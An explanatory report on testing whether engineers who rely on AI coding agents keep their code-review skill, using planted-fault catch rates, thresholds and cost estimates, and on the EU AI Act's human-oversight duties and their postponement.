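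For the test, each engineer reviews 30 changes without AI, at about 15 minutes each but with no strict limit. Ten changes have no known fault, ten have a fault in the team's own code, and ten have a fault in open-source code that nobody on the team knows. The team prepares two such sets. Half the engineers take set A in spring and set B in autumn, and the others do the reverse, so a difference in difficulty between the sets doesn't distort the comparison between spring and autumn.

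Each round gives 200 attempts to find a planted fault. If the team's true catch rate stays at 60%, the measured change between rounds has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 4.9 percentage points.

The team agrees beforehand that a drop of 10 percentage points counts as real. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about once in 50 comparisons. If the true rate fell from 60% to 45%, the measured drop would reach 10 points about 84% of the time. After a drop that large, managers stop raising the output target until the team has found the cause. The separate parts of the results help identify the cause, but each part has fewer attempts, so only larger differences count.

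| Result | Likely weakness | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate in unfamiliar code falls by 14 points or more | General skill | Four hours of hand-written work a week instead of two |
| Catch rate falls by that much only in the team's own code | Understanding of the codebase | Authors explain changes aloud to reviewers, and engineers rotate |
| Test results hold steady, but reviewers catch at least 16 points fewer faults in ordinary review than in the team's own code on the test | Time or attention | Limit of eight reviews a week instead of 12 |

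These scores should lead to changes for the team, not for individuals. People may get better at taking the test, which could hide a small loss of skill. After a year everyone has seen both sets of faults, so the team needs new ones. Engineers from another team could try the old and new faults to see whether they are equally hard.

Whether the plan pays for itself depends on how many faults it prevents. If one change in 25 is faulty, the team's 5,000 reviews a year include 200 faulty changes. At $12,000 per missed fault, the plan covers its net cost if reviewers catch about eight more of them a year, which means a catch rate about four percentage points higher than it would be without the plan. The test can reveal a serious decline, but it can't reliably detect a four-point difference, so the team may not be able to tell whether the plan has paid for itself.

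### What a mandate would have to measure

A mandate that only requires engineers to use AI every week hardly conflicts with this plan, since two hours of hand-written work leave 38 for everything else. An output target does conflict with it, because when practice takes 8% of the team's time, engineers must produce about 9% more in each remaining hour to meet the same target. They would probably drop the practice first, so the company has to lower the target to match.

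A target for the AI-written share of code needs to exclude code written during practice hours. Otherwise an engineer who practises as agreed looks slow to adopt AI.

The company would also have to measure the rate at which reviewers catch planted faults, to tell whether they are getting worse, and the hours each reviewer has for the changes in her queue, to tell whether she had time to read the code. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using records of engineers' sessions with agents to measure how often and how long people inspect the output. They caution that steady figures are not evidence of good understanding. The company can use these figures to decide where to investigate, but the catch rate is a better basis for changing the mandate.

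Finally, managers have to commit to a threshold before they see the results. If they choose it afterwards, they can blame a bad score on an unusually hard set of faults and leave the output target unchanged.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires competent human overseers only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support.

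Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on July 27. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the duties will now start on December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendment did not change the wording on competence.

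Ordinary software work appears to fall outside these duties. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists employment screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure among the uses in Annex III. An agent that writes a shop's cancellation feature does none of these things. The classification depends on a system's purpose and how an organisation uses it, so the same agent could help build a high-risk product. If a bank's engineers use an agent to write a credit-scoring system, the bank will need competent people to oversee the scoring, but Article 26 doesn't extend that requirement to the engineers who reviewed the code.

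The maker of a high-risk system must have a quality management system, which could include rules for code review. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the first official standard for this came out in October 2026 and the others are still in development.

Even where Article 26 applies, it sets no test of competence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A record of how many planted faults the overseers caught would be better evidence.
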